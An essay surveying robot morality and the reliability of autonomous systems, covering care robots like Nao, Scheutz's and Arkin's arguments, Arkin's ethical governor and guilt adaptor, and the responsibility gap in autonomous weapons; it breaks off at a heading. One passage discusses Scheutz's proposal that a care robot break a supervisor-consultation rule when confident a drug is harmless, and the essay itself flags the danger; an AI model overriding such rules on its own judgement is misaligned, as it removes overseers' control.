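# Robot Morality, Models of Moral Cognition, and the Reliability of Autonomous Systems

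## What robot morality and reliability mean

Robot morality, or machine ethics, is the project of building artificial moral agents, which are machines programmed to take moral considerations into account when they select an action. The field draws on philosophy, computer science and psychology, and its practitioners mostly have in mind machines that work near people without a human controlling them, such as care robots, driverless vehicles and some weapons. Whether moral reasoning makes such machines more reliable, less reliable or neither is an open question, partly because people use "reliable", "predictable", "safe" and "moral" interchangeably.

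*Robot Be Good*, published in Scientific American, describes a program that decides when a robot should remind a patient to take medicine and when it should report a refusal. Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, wrote the program and ran it on Nao, a humanoid robot made by Aldebaran Robotics. An overseer, typically a physician, first enters the time of the dose, the most harm that missing it could do, how long that harm would take to occur, the most good the dose could do, and how long the patient has before losing that good. The program then calculates how far the robot is satisfying or violating its duties to secure the medicine's benefit, prevent harm, and respect the autonomy of the patient, whom the Andersons assume to be adult and competent. These levels change over time. Nao issues a reminder once that becomes preferable to staying quiet,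 and it e-mails the overseer only when the patient could suffer harm or lose considerable benefit. Reminding too often or e-mailing too soon violates autonomy. Nao might therefore e-mail the same morning about a refused heart drug but never about a refused vitamin tablet.

The Andersons used a learning algorithm to derive the principle that ranks these duties. They gave it cases in which people had already settled on the right answer, and it produced a general rule that the robot should challenge the patient's decision whenever doing otherwise would fail to prevent harm or would severely neglect the patient's welfare. They did this at the design stage and then fixed the rule in Nao's code, so the robot follows the same rule with a patient as it did in the laboratory.

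Mitchell Waldrop first used the term "machine ethics" in a 1987 article for *AI Magazine*, according to *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents* (van Wynsberghe and Robbins, 2018). The field's first large meeting was a 2005 symposium of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, which included papers on a utilitarian household robot ("Utilibot"), Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics and the "ambiguous ethical status" of autonomous robots (AAAI, 2005). In 2014, the US Office of Naval Research funded Tufts University, Brown University and Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute to give robots a working sense of right and wrong. Bertram Malle, the project's psychologist at Brown, told Kevin Stacey in an interview for the university that his laboratory would begin with moral cognition, the mental processes by which people judge acts, assign blame and decide what they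 ought to do. Computer scientists would then build a prototype, and experiments would test whether people trusted its judgements.

### Kinds of moral machine

Most writers start from James Moor's classification in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009). An *ethical impact agent* is any machine whose actions have ethical consequences, intended or not. Moor's example is a digital watch that gets its owner to appointments on time. An *implicit ethical agent* is designed to avoid doing wrong but doesn't represent moral considerations. Examples are cockpit alarms that warn of nearby ground and cash machines that check the account before paying out. An *explicit ethical agent* represents moral considerations and reasons with them to choose an action. In Moor's phrase, it acts from ethics and not merely according to ethics. A *full ethical agent*, of which an ordinary adult is the standard example,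 does this too, and also has consciousness, free will and intentionality, meaning thoughts that are about something.

In the medicine round, an alarm clock by the bed is an impact agent, a pillbox with a timed lock is an implicit agent, Nao is an explicit agent and the nurse is a full agent. Moor recommended that the field aim for explicit agents, because he thought full agency was too high a goal for robots and implicit agency too low. The scheme is still in use, and Czyszczoń (2025) asks how well it serves regulators under the European Union's AI Act. However, it classifies machines by how they arrive at an action and doesn't measure how often the action is right, so a pillbox with a good lock may do less harm than a robot that has a full set of duties but reasons badly about them.

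Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen, who wrote *Moral Machines*, place technologies along two dimensions: autonomy, which is what a machine can do by itself, and ethical sensitivity, which is how much morally relevant information it can use. A hammer has neither. A machine has *operational morality* when its designers have foreseen the situations it will meet and programmed its responses, so that the moral significance of what it does lies with the people who make and use it. It has *functional morality* when it can assess and respond to moral challenges itself. According to *From Asimov's laws to real world challenges*, this becomes necessary once the possible courses of action exceed what designers can specify in advance.

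The two schemes do not match exactly. A profile of Wallach in Yale Scientific gives a patient refusing medication as an example of *operational* morality, because any competent designer can foresee such a refusal. Nao is explicit in Moor's sense because it represents duties and weighs them, but it does so in a situation that its designers had fully mapped. An explicit moral reasoner can therefore work in surroundings as closed as a cash machine's, and success there is weak evidence of how it would behave elsewhere.

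Models of robot morality also differ in where the morality comes from. *Top-down* models apply stated principles, such as utilitarianism or Asimov's laws. *Bottom-up* models learn from cases or from reward. *Hybrid* models do both. Ramanayake and Nallur (2024), in *Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants*, class the Andersons' system as a hybrid because people named the duties and the ranking came from examples. They also describe the drawbacks of each design. Top-down rules have to cover every situation in the domain, and they cite an estimate that adapting a driverless car's rule book to its locality takes nearly 200 rules. Bottom-up systems adapt more easily, but nothing guarantees that what they learn is ethical, and a neural network trained on the behaviour of care workers may act inconsistently even on cases it saw in training. In a hybrid, the two parts can interfere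 with each other.

### Reliability, predictability and safety

Engineers define *reliability* as the probability that a system does what it is required to do, under stated conditions, for a stated time. A robot's reliability can therefore be given only for a particular task, setting and period. *Predictability* is how well a person with specified knowledge can say in advance what a system will do. *Safety* is freedom from unacceptable risk of harm.

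A system can be predictable, reliable or safe without being all three. Moor describes an imaginary program with the millennium bug, which stores years as two digits and so treats dates after 2000 as earlier than those of the late twentieth century. Anyone who has read its code can say exactly which dates it will get wrong, so it is predictable but, since 2000, unreliable. AlphaGo, Google's program for the board game Go, is reliable but unpredictable, since it wins even though its designers may have no idea which move comes next. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins point out that it is also safe because of its setting, where a surprising move hurts nobody. A drug dispenser that delivered precisely the prescribed dose would be reliable but unsafe if the prescription were wrong. A care robot that never left its charging corner would be useless, but safe as long as a nurse still did the round.

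Predictability also depends on who is predicting. An engineer with Nao's code and the physician's figures could work out when the next reminder is due, but the patient could not. Moor suggests that laypeople will use what the philosopher Daniel Dennett calls the intentional stance, predicting a complex machine's behaviour by treating it as if it had beliefs and goals. If Moor is right, explicit moral principles could make a robot easier for a patient to predict, as long as the robot's principles are the ones the patient assumes it has.

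Safety is also different from morality. The safest course for Nao might be to always e-mail the doctor at the first refusal, but this would override the autonomy of a competent adult. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins argue more generally that machine ethicists who build moral machines only to prevent harm want safe machines, and should call them that.

### Where a machine's conduct goes wrong

When a robot does the wrong thing, the fault can lie in the requirement it was given, its perception, its moral judgement, or its execution of the chosen act. The Andersons' designs separate most of these. Their slides for a later care robot, hosted by Internet2 (2017), list perceptions ("refused medication", "ignored warning", "low battery"), seven duties, and six actions that the program scores against the duties. When a reminder is due, reminding scores +1 for honouring commitments and every other action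 scores −1. Warning the patient loses one point for autonomy, and notifying the overseer loses two.

The *requirement* is what people have told the robot to achieve. In Ramanayake and Nallur's simulation, a resident acknowledges a reminder but does not take the medicine. The robot can report this to an off-site care worker at once, log it and reset the timer, or remind the resident again, though endless reminding amounts to logging. Its rules forbid it to disobey the user, but also require it to report any resident who acknowledges a reminder and skips the dose. These rules conflict if the resident says "don't tell anyone". People also differ about requirements. In interviews for *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?* (2025), every group put residents' autonomy ahead of care when a resident refuses to go to a therapy session. One relative said the robot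 "should motivate but not decide". However, one respondent put safety first where staff might be unable to find a resident afterwards.

*Perception* fails, for example, when a camera misses the patient swallowing the pill. *Judgement* fails when the program has the right facts but weighs them badly, and *execution* fails when the robot's e-mail doesn't send. The line between perception and judgement is not always sharp. In *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (2019), the Andersons discuss a patient who asks a care robot for a fourth glass of wine. Respect for the patient's autonomy is a reason to pour it, but preventing harm may be a reason to refuse. They say that if the doctor has left an instruction to call her when the patient drinks more than a set amount, the robot should call her and refuse the wine. The instruction settles the moral question, but the robot still has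 to count the glasses correctly.

An invented example shows why it matters which stage is weak. Suppose the requirement is right and, for any one reminder, perception succeeds with probability 0.95, judgement with 0.99 and execution with 0.999. If the three succeed or fail independently, the probability that all succeed is 0.95 × 0.99 × 0.999, or about 94.0%. The table compares two improvements and gives the chance of thirty faultless daily reminders in a row, assuming the days are independent.

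| Invented case | Perception | Judgement | Execution | One reminder | Thirty in a row |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.999 | 94.0% | 15% |
| Perfect judgement | 0.95 | 1 | 0.999 | 94.9% | 21% |
| Better perception | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.999 | 97.9% | 53% |

In this example, flawless moral judgement would raise the system's reliability by less than one percentage point, while a better camera would raise it by nearly four. This depends on the figures used. If moral judgement had a reliability of 0.80, it would be the least reliable component, and the money should go to improving it.

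The weakest part of this calculation is its assumption that failures are independent. The assumption matters little for a single reminder, because with these three success rates the overall success rate must lie between 93.9% and 95.0% however the failures overlap. Over a month, it can cause a large error. If every failure comes from a lasting cause, such as a badly placed lamp in certain rooms, about 94% of patients get a faultless month and the rest get a failure every day.

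A worse problem is that the stages may not have separate success rates. A program that calls a nurse whenever the camera's view is doubtful uses judgement to compensate for poor perception, and multiplying the rates ignores this. But richer moral reasoning needs more facts, such as whether a patient is confused or frightened, and the robot may misperceive any of them. Malle warned Stacey against hoping to build "a single moral module" in a robot, since he expects moral competence to be spread over perception, learning, decision-making and communication. If he is right, changing how a robot judges would also change the success rates of the other stages.

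### Two rival claims

One claim is that machines in open environments need moral reasoning to be reliable. In *Why Machine Ethics?*, Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006) observe that many teams build the parts of a modern system and no one may understand how the whole will respond to new inputs. They conclude that such a system will need "ethical subroutines". In *The Challenge of Moral Machines*, Wallach limits the claim to machines likely to encounter circumstances their designers could not anticipate, and says programmed responses are enough for simple applications.

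The opposing claim is that moral reasoning makes machines harder to predict. In *Moral Emotions for Autonomous Agents*, Gomila and Amengual (2012) say that predictability and reliability "pull against" autonomy, by which they mean flexibility in new circumstances. Their concern is about autonomy in general, but it also applies to any moral reasoner meant to provide that flexibility.

A robot could do the right thing more often and also be harder for the people around it to predict. A nurse may well accept that trade-off, but it is harder to accept for an autonomous weapon system, because a commander has to decide whether to activate it before seeing what it does. On one disputed definition, such a system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention.

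## Arguments for and against giving machines moral reasoning

Matthias Scheutz, a computer scientist at Tufts University who worked with Malle on the Navy-funded project, thinks engineers cannot make autonomous robots safe enough without giving them moral reasoning. Scheutz, in *The need for moral competency in autonomous agent architectures*, argues roughly as follows:

1. Robots that work among people will meet situations their designers did not foresee.
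2. A built-in precaution prevents harm only in the kinds of situation its designer had in mind.
3. Almost any everyday situation can become one in which the robot will hurt somebody by acting, or by failing to act.
4. So robots that have only built-in precautions will hurt people. Short of keeping autonomous robots out of use, which Scheutz considers unrealistic, the only way to minimise the harm is to build robots that recognise such situations and reason about them much as people do.

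In one of his everyday examples, a robot vacuum cleaner starts up while a cat is sitting on it, and the cat jumps off and sprains an ankle. In another, a warehouse robot stops abruptly because its obstacle avoidance has detected a worker, and the worker runs into it, so the precaution itself causes the injury. Both machines are implicit ethical agents.

Scheutz considers how engineers might patch the precautions and finds a problem with each patch. Suppose a program has a rule to perform a certain action in a certain situation, and the action turns out to be wrong there. The engineer could add a list of forbidden actions for the robot to check. The robot would then do nothing, which may also be wrong, so the engineer could add inaction to the list and have the robot choose the best action that isn't on it. But sometimes every action is on the list. The robot could then choose the action with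 the highest utility, the number its program uses to rank options, but that number may leave out how badly anyone gets hurt. Even if the engineer adds moral costs to the number, a robot that finds a severely wounded person might wait for help because carrying the person uses too much energy. Scheutz doubts that one way of combining moral and other costs will suit every situation. The robot may also lack the data or the time to calculate the utility.

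### What moral competence would consist of

Malle and Scheutz (2015), in *When Will People Regard Robots as Morally Competent Social Partners?*, list five components of what they call moral competence:

- *A system of norms.* These run from concrete rules (don't eat with your fingers) through principles (be polite to the elderly) to values such as respect. People apply different norms in different contexts and keep revising them.
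- *A moral vocabulary* for norms, for violations of them, and for responses such as blame and forgiveness.
- *Moral cognition and affect*, which is the capacity to notice a violation and judge the violator. Someone who leaves a shop in an unpaid-for T-shirt because she forgot to take it off has not stolen it, and a competent judge has to see why.
- *Moral decision and action*, in which norms constrain the agent's own plans.
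- *Moral communication*, which includes criticising others and justifying, excusing or apologising for one's own acts.

Nothing on the list requires consciousness or metaphysical free will, and a robot could have some components without the others. For example, a security monitor might be good at spotting violations but unfit to decide what to do about them. Malle and Scheutz base their standard on what ordinary people expect of one another, so it is better suited to predicting whether people will accept a robot than whether the robot will avoid hurting them.

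Malle says in Robohub's *Teaching robots to behave ethically* (2015) that people are hard for robots to predict but fairly easy for other people to predict, partly because people share norms. A robot that knew these norms would anticipate people better, and so could work more safely beside them. Moral knowledge could plausibly improve reliability in this way, through the robot's perception of people rather than its own moral judgment. Malle also says that robots of the near future will have specific roles in limited contexts, which makes their norms easier to learn. But this also weakens the open-world argument, since designers can foresee more of what happens in a limited context.

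Scheutz is right that precautions fail outside the cases their designers considered, but this isn't enough to establish his conclusion. Designers also supply the concepts and sensors of an explicit moral reasoner. The vacuum cleaner hurt the cat because it didn't detect it, so a rule against hurting cats wouldn't have prevented the injury. Scheutz deliberately sets perception aside to concentrate on decisions, but several of the robots in his own examples fail at perception.

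Scheutz's best case is a care robot whose patient wakes in excruciating pain and asks for a painkiller. The robot must consult a remote supervisor before giving any drug, and the connection is down. He stipulates that the robot knows the drug would be harmless. A human carer might break the rule and justify it afterwards, and he wants robots that can do something similar. A doctor could handle this case by authorising a dose in advance, but could not anticipate every such case. But a real robot would only *believe* that the drug was harmless, and a robot that breaks the rule whenever it is confident is dangerous when it is wrong.

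### Robots as better soldiers

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, compares military robots with the soldiers they would replace. He says in *Military Robotics and the Robotics Community's Responsibility* (2011) that wars will continue. His other premises are that soldiers sometimes break the laws of war and that engineers may be able to build robots that break them less often. He concludes in *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* that such robots could reduce civilian casualties and that calls for an outright ban are premature. He wants a "restricted, careful and graded introduction" of these robots.

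His evidence about soldiers came from a 2006 survey of troops in Iraq by the US Army's Mental Health Advisory Team. Only 47% of soldiers and 38% of Marines agreed that troops should treat noncombatants with dignity and respect. About one in ten reported having hit or kicked a noncombatant, or damaged Iraqi property, when it wasn't necessary. Because these are attitudes and admissions, they don't give a rate of violations per engagement, and the true rate could be higher or lower than troops admit. The figures do show that the human standard is far from perfect, but not whether a robot would do better.

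*Can we program or train robots to be good?* (Sharkey, 2017) sets out six reasons Arkin gives for thinking that robots could behave more ethically than human soldiers. Robots need not protect themselves, may have better sensors, can lack emotions that cloud judgement, need not interpret what they see to fit their expectations, can combine information from several sources faster than people can, and can monitor and report what others do on the battlefield. Most of these advantages have little to do with moral reasoning. A robot with good sensors and no need to protect itself could hold its fire under a very simple rule. Arkin does propose a moral component, an "ethical governor" that blocks attacks which break coded rules, but much of his case does not depend on it.

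Sharkey reports objections by the philosopher Andreas Matthias, who says the rules themselves are too vague to code. The rules of engagement for Kosovo allowed troops to fire on someone "about to commit" an act endangering life if there was no other way to prevent it. To apply that rule, a robot has to judge people's intentions. Matthias also observes that commanders can override the governor when they judge military necessity to be high, so he would call it an adviser, and that it cannot refuse an immoral order as a soldier can. Fleischman's *Just say "no!" to lethal autonomous robotic weapons* also criticises the governor, partly on software engineering grounds.

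Arkin can fairly reply that soldiers also misread intentions, and that robots only need to do so less often for his argument to hold. But his argument is then a prediction about machines that did not exist when he made it.

### Whether moral reasoning is the right remedy

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins would treat Scheutz's robots the way engineers have treated other dangerous machines. Lawn mowers have guards, lift doors have sensors, and people don't use chainsaws around small children. They say that if every machine that could cause harm needed moral reasoning, kettles and fridges would need it too, since a networked appliance can leak its owner's data.

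They also distinguish being in a morally charged situation from having a moral role. A therapy dog in a care home needs training but not moral reasoning. Corti, a program that analyzes emergency calls for signs of a heart attack, is used where lives are at stake, but it advises a human operator, who decides. They conclude that machine ethicists are wrong to call artificial moral agents inevitable.

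In *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents*, machine ethicists defend several positions. Fabio Fossa replies that the task determines whether a machine has a moral role. If a person needs moral agency to do a job, handing the whole job to an autonomous machine hands over the moral part too. Ben Byford adds that people often cannot react quickly enough to make the decision themselves, for example in a driverless car. The Andersons consider it inevitable that machines will act in ways that matter ethically, but say they never claimed that people must delegate moral decisions. They would keep a human in charge wherever the ethics is in dispute. Adam Poulsen wants moral reasoning in care robots, within preset limits, but not in surgical robots, where a change of plan could injure the patient.

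Fossa makes the better argument in this exchange. Corti shows that designers can sometimes divide a job so that a person keeps the moral part, but not that they always can. If a job can't be divided this way, van Wynsberghe and Robbins have to say that no machine should do it, which is a much stronger claim than that the machines don't need ethics.

Another argument for moral machines is that they could refuse improper commands. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins object that it is often unclear what counts as misuse. They imagine a woman who has been drinking and tries to escape a violent partner by car, but the car's breathalyser won't let it start. But a breathalyser lock is the kind of built-in precaution they recommend elsewhere. It fails here because it cannot take her circumstances into account, so the case supports Scheutz at least as much as it supports them.

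Critics have a stronger case against the claim that machines would be better moral reasoners than people. Consistency is good only if the principles are right, and nobody has an agreed list of moral truths to check a machine against. People who leave moral decisions to machines may also lose the skill of making them. Machine ethicists can avoid the first problem by using a narrower standard, such as the law or the cases on which experts agree, but they can then claim only that the machine meets that standard.

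Van Wynsberghe and Robbins challenge the hope that building moral machines will teach people about morality, arguing that ethical theories have little to do with how people actually reason. Alan Winfield, a roboticist who contributed to the *Responses*, thinks modelling simple ethical behaviour is still good science, but he is sceptical about using such machines in the real world. His position is close to theirs, because they call for a moratorium on commercial sale, not on research.

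Paul Formosa and Malcolm Ryan published a long defence of artificial moral agents in 2021, which included a reply to van Wynsberghe and Robbins. They conclude that there are strong reasons to continue developing such agents responsibly, and that people should debate which kind suits which context and purpose instead of accepting or rejecting them all. This seems right, but if the answer depends on context, defenders of moral reasoning in robots can't claim that robots need it in general, and have to show in each setting that a simpler machine would do worse.

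### Trust and unpredictability

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins see an inconsistency in asking the public to trust moral machines while arguing that the machines need morality because nobody can predict them. In *Ethical Decision Making in Robots*, Alaieri and Vellino say that people have grounds to trust a robot only if they know which ethical principles it applies, can predict how it will apply them, and can get an explanation afterwards. A robot that keeps learning may change how it generates and ranks its options, which would make its behaviour harder to predict and explain, and so harder to trust.

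Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from its Twitter followers, some of whom soon coaxed it into racist and sexist remarks that its programmers had not predicted. Trust could be a problem even when a machine reasons well. If a robot solved a complicated dilemma correctly by calculating more consequences than any person could, an observer might wrongly think the decision unethical and, without an explanation, would have no reason to trust it.

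This objection applies to learning rather than to moral reasoning. Alaieri and Vellino think that a robot with explicit rules of duty could give clear explanations, and an adaptive controller with no moral content would be as opaque as Tay. They also mention repeated good experience with a robot's decisions as a basis for relying on it. A long record under similar conditions may be better evidence of reliability than a clear explanation, although the record becomes weaker evidence whenever the robot changes itself.

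### Judgement, reasons and concern

Some philosophers think that machines could never have the right kind of morality, however well engineers build them. Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser start from the premise that no list of rules can capture moral judgement. They think it also takes something like moral imagination, or the ability to see a fact as a moral consideration, or to adjust principles and verdicts on cases until they fit together. They conclude that robots cannot replicate human moral judgement because they cannot have these abilities, and that it is wrong to deploy autonomous weapons in the hope that they will.

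Duncan MacIntosh (2014) takes nearly the opposite view. He argues that law and morality resemble automata in their structure, and that people should automate law enforcement as far as possible because machines can lack human biases. His argument is more convincing for the law than for morality, and the Kosovo rule suggests that even the law has its limits. Another reply is that bottom-up models don't need written rules. A network that learns from human verdicts might match them even though no list of rules captures them. But the premise does make testing harder, because without a rule that fixes the right answer, testers have to ask people for verdicts case by case, and people disagree.

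The three philosophers have another objection, which applies even if autonomous weapons make no mistakes. Suppose a soldier joins a just war because he enjoys killing, but only ever kills legitimate targets. Many people would feel that something is wrong with sending him, even though his conduct is faultless. An autonomous weapon is similar because it cannot act for the right reasons. The philosophers grant, for the sake of argument, that the machine has perfect *moral performance*, meaning that its outputs are morally appropriate for whatever reason, but they deny that it produces those outputs because of the morally relevant considerations.

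It is hard to know how much weight this objection should have. Most people would probably send the unpleasant soldier instead of his decent comrade if he would kill ten fewer civilians. The objection may also apply to too many machines, since a driverless car doesn't brake for the right reasons either. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser hope to confine their objection to weapons, but they admit that any sound objection to autonomous weapons may also apply to unarmed machines.

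Amanda Sharkey doubts that a robot could have moral motivation, because she thinks morality has a biological basis. In her view, people care about others because they are living, social animals who have to look after themselves and their young, whereas a robot has no life to maintain and so no basis for moral concern. Malle and Scheutz answer a similar claim, that a moral robot would have to feel the pain of others. They say that feeling someone's pain matters because it usually leads people to reduce it, and that few people would insist that a robot that reduced pain through careful attention wasn't acting morally. This is a good answer about conduct, but it leaves open whether careful attention would be as dependable as concern in situations nobody has prepared the robot for.

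Sharkey concludes that researchers can keep trying to build ethical robots, or people can keep robots out of situations that demand moral competence. She sees something to gain from both but considers the second more responsible.

### The responsibility gap

Robert Sparrow, an Australian philosopher, introduced the best-known objection to autonomous weapons in his 2007 essay "Killer Robots":

1. It is only permissible to fight a war if somebody can justly answer for the deaths that it causes.
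2. If a weapon really makes its own choices, neither its programmers nor the commander who sends it controls them, so it would be unfair to blame these people for what it does.
3. The weapon cannot answer for its choices either, because nobody can punish it in any meaningful sense.
4. So nobody can answer for the deaths, and using the weapon is wrong.

How much this argument covers depends on what "autonomous" means. *Robots and Respect*, a later article by Sparrow, describes a spectrum from antipersonnel mines, which "decide" when to explode using a pressure sensor, to human beings. Whoever lays a mine is responsible for it, and a human soldier is responsible for his own actions. The responsibility gap lies between these extremes, where a machine is too independent for its commander to be responsible for it but not enough of a person to be responsible for itself. Moral reasoning could therefore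 make the problem worse, because each decision that engineers leave to the robot's judgement instead of setting by rule weakens the case for blaming the people who wrote the rules.

George Lucas, a philosopher at the US Naval Postgraduate School, denies that there is a gap. In his view, a machine without beliefs, intentions or desires cannot commit a war crime, and the law already deals with the people who design, make and use it. In *Legal and Ethical Precepts Governing Emerging Military Technologies*, Lucas (2013) proposes product liability, with compensation for victims, when a machine malfunctions even though its makers took due care. He would treat makers who wilfully disregard safety or falsify tests as guilty of criminal negligence or a war crime.

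This covers most of the cases that worried Sparrow. Others can blame a commander for the risk he takes when he activates a weapon without knowing what it will do. But if everyone exercises due care and the weapon still kills a family, Lucas's scheme provides compensation without identifying anyone to blame. Sparrow would call that a gap. The same gap exists when an ordinary missile goes astray, and few people think that makes missiles impermissible.

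### Safe and lawful, not moral

Lucas would rather not discuss robot morality at all. He argues that people need unmanned systems to serve their programmed purposes without error or accident, and to comply with the law of armed conflict and the rules of engagement, and that none of this requires anything like human moral cognition. He calls computer models of moral cognition fascinating but speculative, and concludes that engineers should write the main ethical concerns into design specifications and hold off until they can meet them. "We neither want nor need our unmanned systems to be ethical," he writes. Green reports in *Robot Morality* (2013) that Lucas answered "no" in a talk when asked whether a machine could have a conscience, and "maybe" when asked whether engineers could design one to comply with the laws of war and the demands of morality.

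In *Automated warfare*, Lucas gives the example of an unmanned underwater vehicle that is following another country's submarine when the submarine escapes into a protected marine sanctuary. A human captain would have standing orders to contact headquarters for clearance or else break off the pursuit. Programmers can give the vehicle the same orders, and it then behaves as well as the captain would, although it is only an implicit ethical agent. *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022), on the American Philosophical Association's blog, quotes Lucas's view that morality and legality are properties of the whole system, including its people, and not of its machines alone.

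Instead of requiring machines to reason morally, Lucas proposes a standard he calls the modified Arkin test. Under this test, people may use a machine alongside or in place of soldiers if it complies with the law and the rules of engagement at least as reliably and consistently as soldiers do in similar circumstances. Testers must set numerical benchmarks for human performance in advance. If a machine is expected to both improve compliance and reduce risk to one's own side, Lucas thinks using it is morally required. But he also says that nobody may delegate the decision to attack solely to a machine without human oversight, so a machine that passed the test would still need supervision.

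Lucas's position is the easiest in this debate to check, which counts strongly in its favour, but it is still demanding. Suppose, hypothetically, that soldiers break a certain rule in one engagement out of a thousand. A machine would have to complete about 3,000 independent test engagements without a violation before testers could be 95% confident that its rate was no higher, and those engagements would have to resemble the ones it will face. Testers would also need to know the human rate, which troop surveys like the one Arkin used don't supply.

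The underwater case is also an easy one for Lucas's position, as he partly admits when he calls such missions "highly scripted". The standing orders cover problems that someone foresaw, but Scheutz's argument is about unforeseen problems, where Lucas's vehicle can only call headquarters or give up. That is often the right response for a vehicle on a reconnaissance mission, but less often for a robot nurse that has lost its connection or a car in the middle of a motorway.

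Lucas cannot keep moral judgement out of the law completely, either. The law of armed conflict forbids attacks whose expected harm to civilians is excessive in relation to the military advantage, and deciding what is excessive is a moral judgement as much as a legal one. A machine applying this rule by itself would need something that looks much like moral reasoning. Lucas's position is strongest when people settle such questions before the mission and leave the machine with questions of fact.

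### What evidence could settle

In *The Ethics & Morality of Robotic Warfare*, Horowitz separates whether autonomous weapons would be more effective than other weapons from whether they raise moral problems by their nature. One can similarly divide the objections to machine moral reasoning in general by asking which would still apply to a machine that never made a mistake.

If a machine's decisions matched good moral judgement, its unpredictability would no longer be much of a worry, and it would not matter in practice whether moral judgement can be codified. These disputes are about reliability, as are Scheutz's claim that precautions will fail in open settings, Arkin's claim that robots will outdo soldiers, and Lucas's claim that lawful programming is enough. Deciding between Scheutz and Lucas would require comparing the same robot, doing the same job, with moral reasoning and with simpler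 safeguards, including in situations its designers had not prepared for. Neither Scheutz's imagined robots nor a survey of soldiers can provide that comparison.

The objection about right reasons would remain, because it does not depend on errors. The objection from dignity would also remain. It holds that a person's death should not be the output of a process that cannot grasp what a life is worth. Sparrow defends a version of it in *Robots and Respect*, arguing that autonomous weapons fail to respect the humanity of the enemy. He concedes that its strongest form requires thinking of the robot itself as the killer. If the robot is merely a means by which soldiers kill, whether using it is disrespectful depends largely on convention.

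Responsibility belongs partly on each side. A machine that never erred would cause no wrongful deaths, and much of the practical concern about the responsibility gap would disappear. But Sparrow's premise covers every death in war, including lawful ones, so anyone who accepts it will still want to know who decided to kill.

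## Models built from explicit moral rules

Some moral reasoners in this debate are working programs. Arkin's laboratory built a filter for armed drones, two researchers at Rensselaer expressed in formal logic an old principle about harmful side effects, and the Andersons built a tool that learns from ethicists how to rank duties. People can read the rules in all three, so they can work out by hand some of the cases where the programs would go wrong.

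### The ethical governor

Arkin named his ethical governor after the device James Watt invented to keep steam engines within safe limits. The ethical governor sits between the software that proposes a robot's actions and the hardware that performs them. It can block an attack or change how the robot carries it out, but it never starts one. *An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System* (Arkin, Ulam and Duncan, 2009) presents a prototype, and *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems* (Arkin, Ulam and Wagner) explains the algorithm.

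Each time the robot proposes an action, the governor receives the proposal, data from the robot's sensors, and facts about the mission, such as the borders of the "kill zones" where commanders have authorised attacks. One module turns these inputs into a new set of logical assertions, for example that the target is inside a kill zone or near a medical facility. A second module compares the assertions with a stored list of constraints. The rules of engagement supply both obligations and prohibitions, and the laws of war supply further prohibitions. Each constraint has a plain-language description and a logical form, such as "TargetDiscriminated AND TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark" for the one that protects cultural property. "Discriminated" means that the robot has identified the target with enough certainty.

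The program considers an attack only if people have authorised lethal force, there is a military need for it, and somebody has accepted responsibility. It then takes these steps:

1. It checks that it has identified the target with enough certainty.
2. It checks that every prohibition is false. If one is true, it blocks the attack and reports the reason. If the target has surrendered or is wounded, it asks friendly forces to take a prisoner.
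3. It checks that at least one obligation is true. An attack that is merely permitted does not go ahead.
4. It searches the available weapons, aiming patterns and firing positions for the combination most likely to destroy the target with the least collateral damage. It allows the attack only if that damage is proportionate to the target's military importance.

Arkin and colleagues tested the governor in a simulator called MissionLab. In one scenario, loosely based on a real event, a drone flies a set route with orders to attack enemy soldiers, small convoys and tanks inside kill zones. Commanders know of no important targets in the area, so military necessity is low. The drone finds enemy soldiers attending a funeral inside a kill zone. Its controller proposes an attack, as it does for any enemy it has identified. The simulation counts the cemetery as a cultural landmark, so the prohibition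 on attacking cultural property applies. The governor blocks the attack and gives the commander the reason.

Most people would probably want this result, but the governor reaches it because of the cemetery, not the mourners. If the same people held the ceremony in an open field, this prohibition would not apply, and the drone might fire if it estimated that collateral damage would be low. It would also have to tell the soldiers from the relatives, which the simulation does in advance. Arkin and colleagues assume accurate target identification and admit that this was beyond the state of the art in most situations, although they expect robots to become better at it than people. The scenario therefore shows that the program follows its rules when it has the right facts, but doesn't show how often it would have them.

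Arkin told the science writer Paul Hyman that he did not know whether the US Defense Department would use his design. In a Robohub interview, he told Weng that his laboratory had developed an "intervening" governor for health care.

### A running total called guilt

Arkin's *ethical adaptor* responds to strikes that go wrong despite the governor. After each strike, the robot compares the damage it predicted with the damage that it or nearby troops observe. If the difference is large enough, the program adds points to a variable called guilt. Operators can also add points by criticising the robot. Arkin and colleagues stress that the robot feels nothing and that the variable only changes what the robot can do.

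The total never falls during a mission. The program disables each class of weapon once the total passes that class's threshold, which is lowest for the most destructive weapons. When the total reaches its maximum, the program disables every weapon. The robot can still do reconnaissance, and an operator who accepts responsibility can override the restriction.

In the test scenario, an unmanned helicopter drops a guided bomb on an enemy unit and predicts no harm to civilians. Two noncombatants die and the blast badly damages a building. The formula gives 1 point for each noncombatant death, 50 for each unit by which such deaths exceed what the target's importance allowed, and 25 for each unit of excess damage to buildings. It then multiplies the sum by 0.75, the factor for a mission of medium importance:

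0.75 × (2 × 1 + 1 × 50 + 1 × 25) = 57.75

The maximum is 100. This is enough to disable the bombs, so the helicopter uses missiles on its next target. It again does more harm than it predicted and loses all its weapons.

The two deaths contribute only 1.5 of the 57.75 points, and the rest comes from harm beyond what the robot had expected. A strike that killed two civilians exactly as predicted, and within what the mission allowed, would add only 1.5 points, so it would take 67 such strikes to disarm the robot. Arkin and colleagues call their weights arbitrary placeholders, but with these weights the variable mainly measures how wrong the robot's predictions have been.

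That may make it a better safety device than a measure of guilt would be. If the robot has badly underestimated collateral damage once, the estimates the governor relies on are suspect, and taking away the largest weapons is sensible. An engineer could build the same mechanism without the moral vocabulary and call the variable "prediction error". However, the mechanism acts only after people have been harmed, which happens twice in the scenario.

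### Double effect in formal logic

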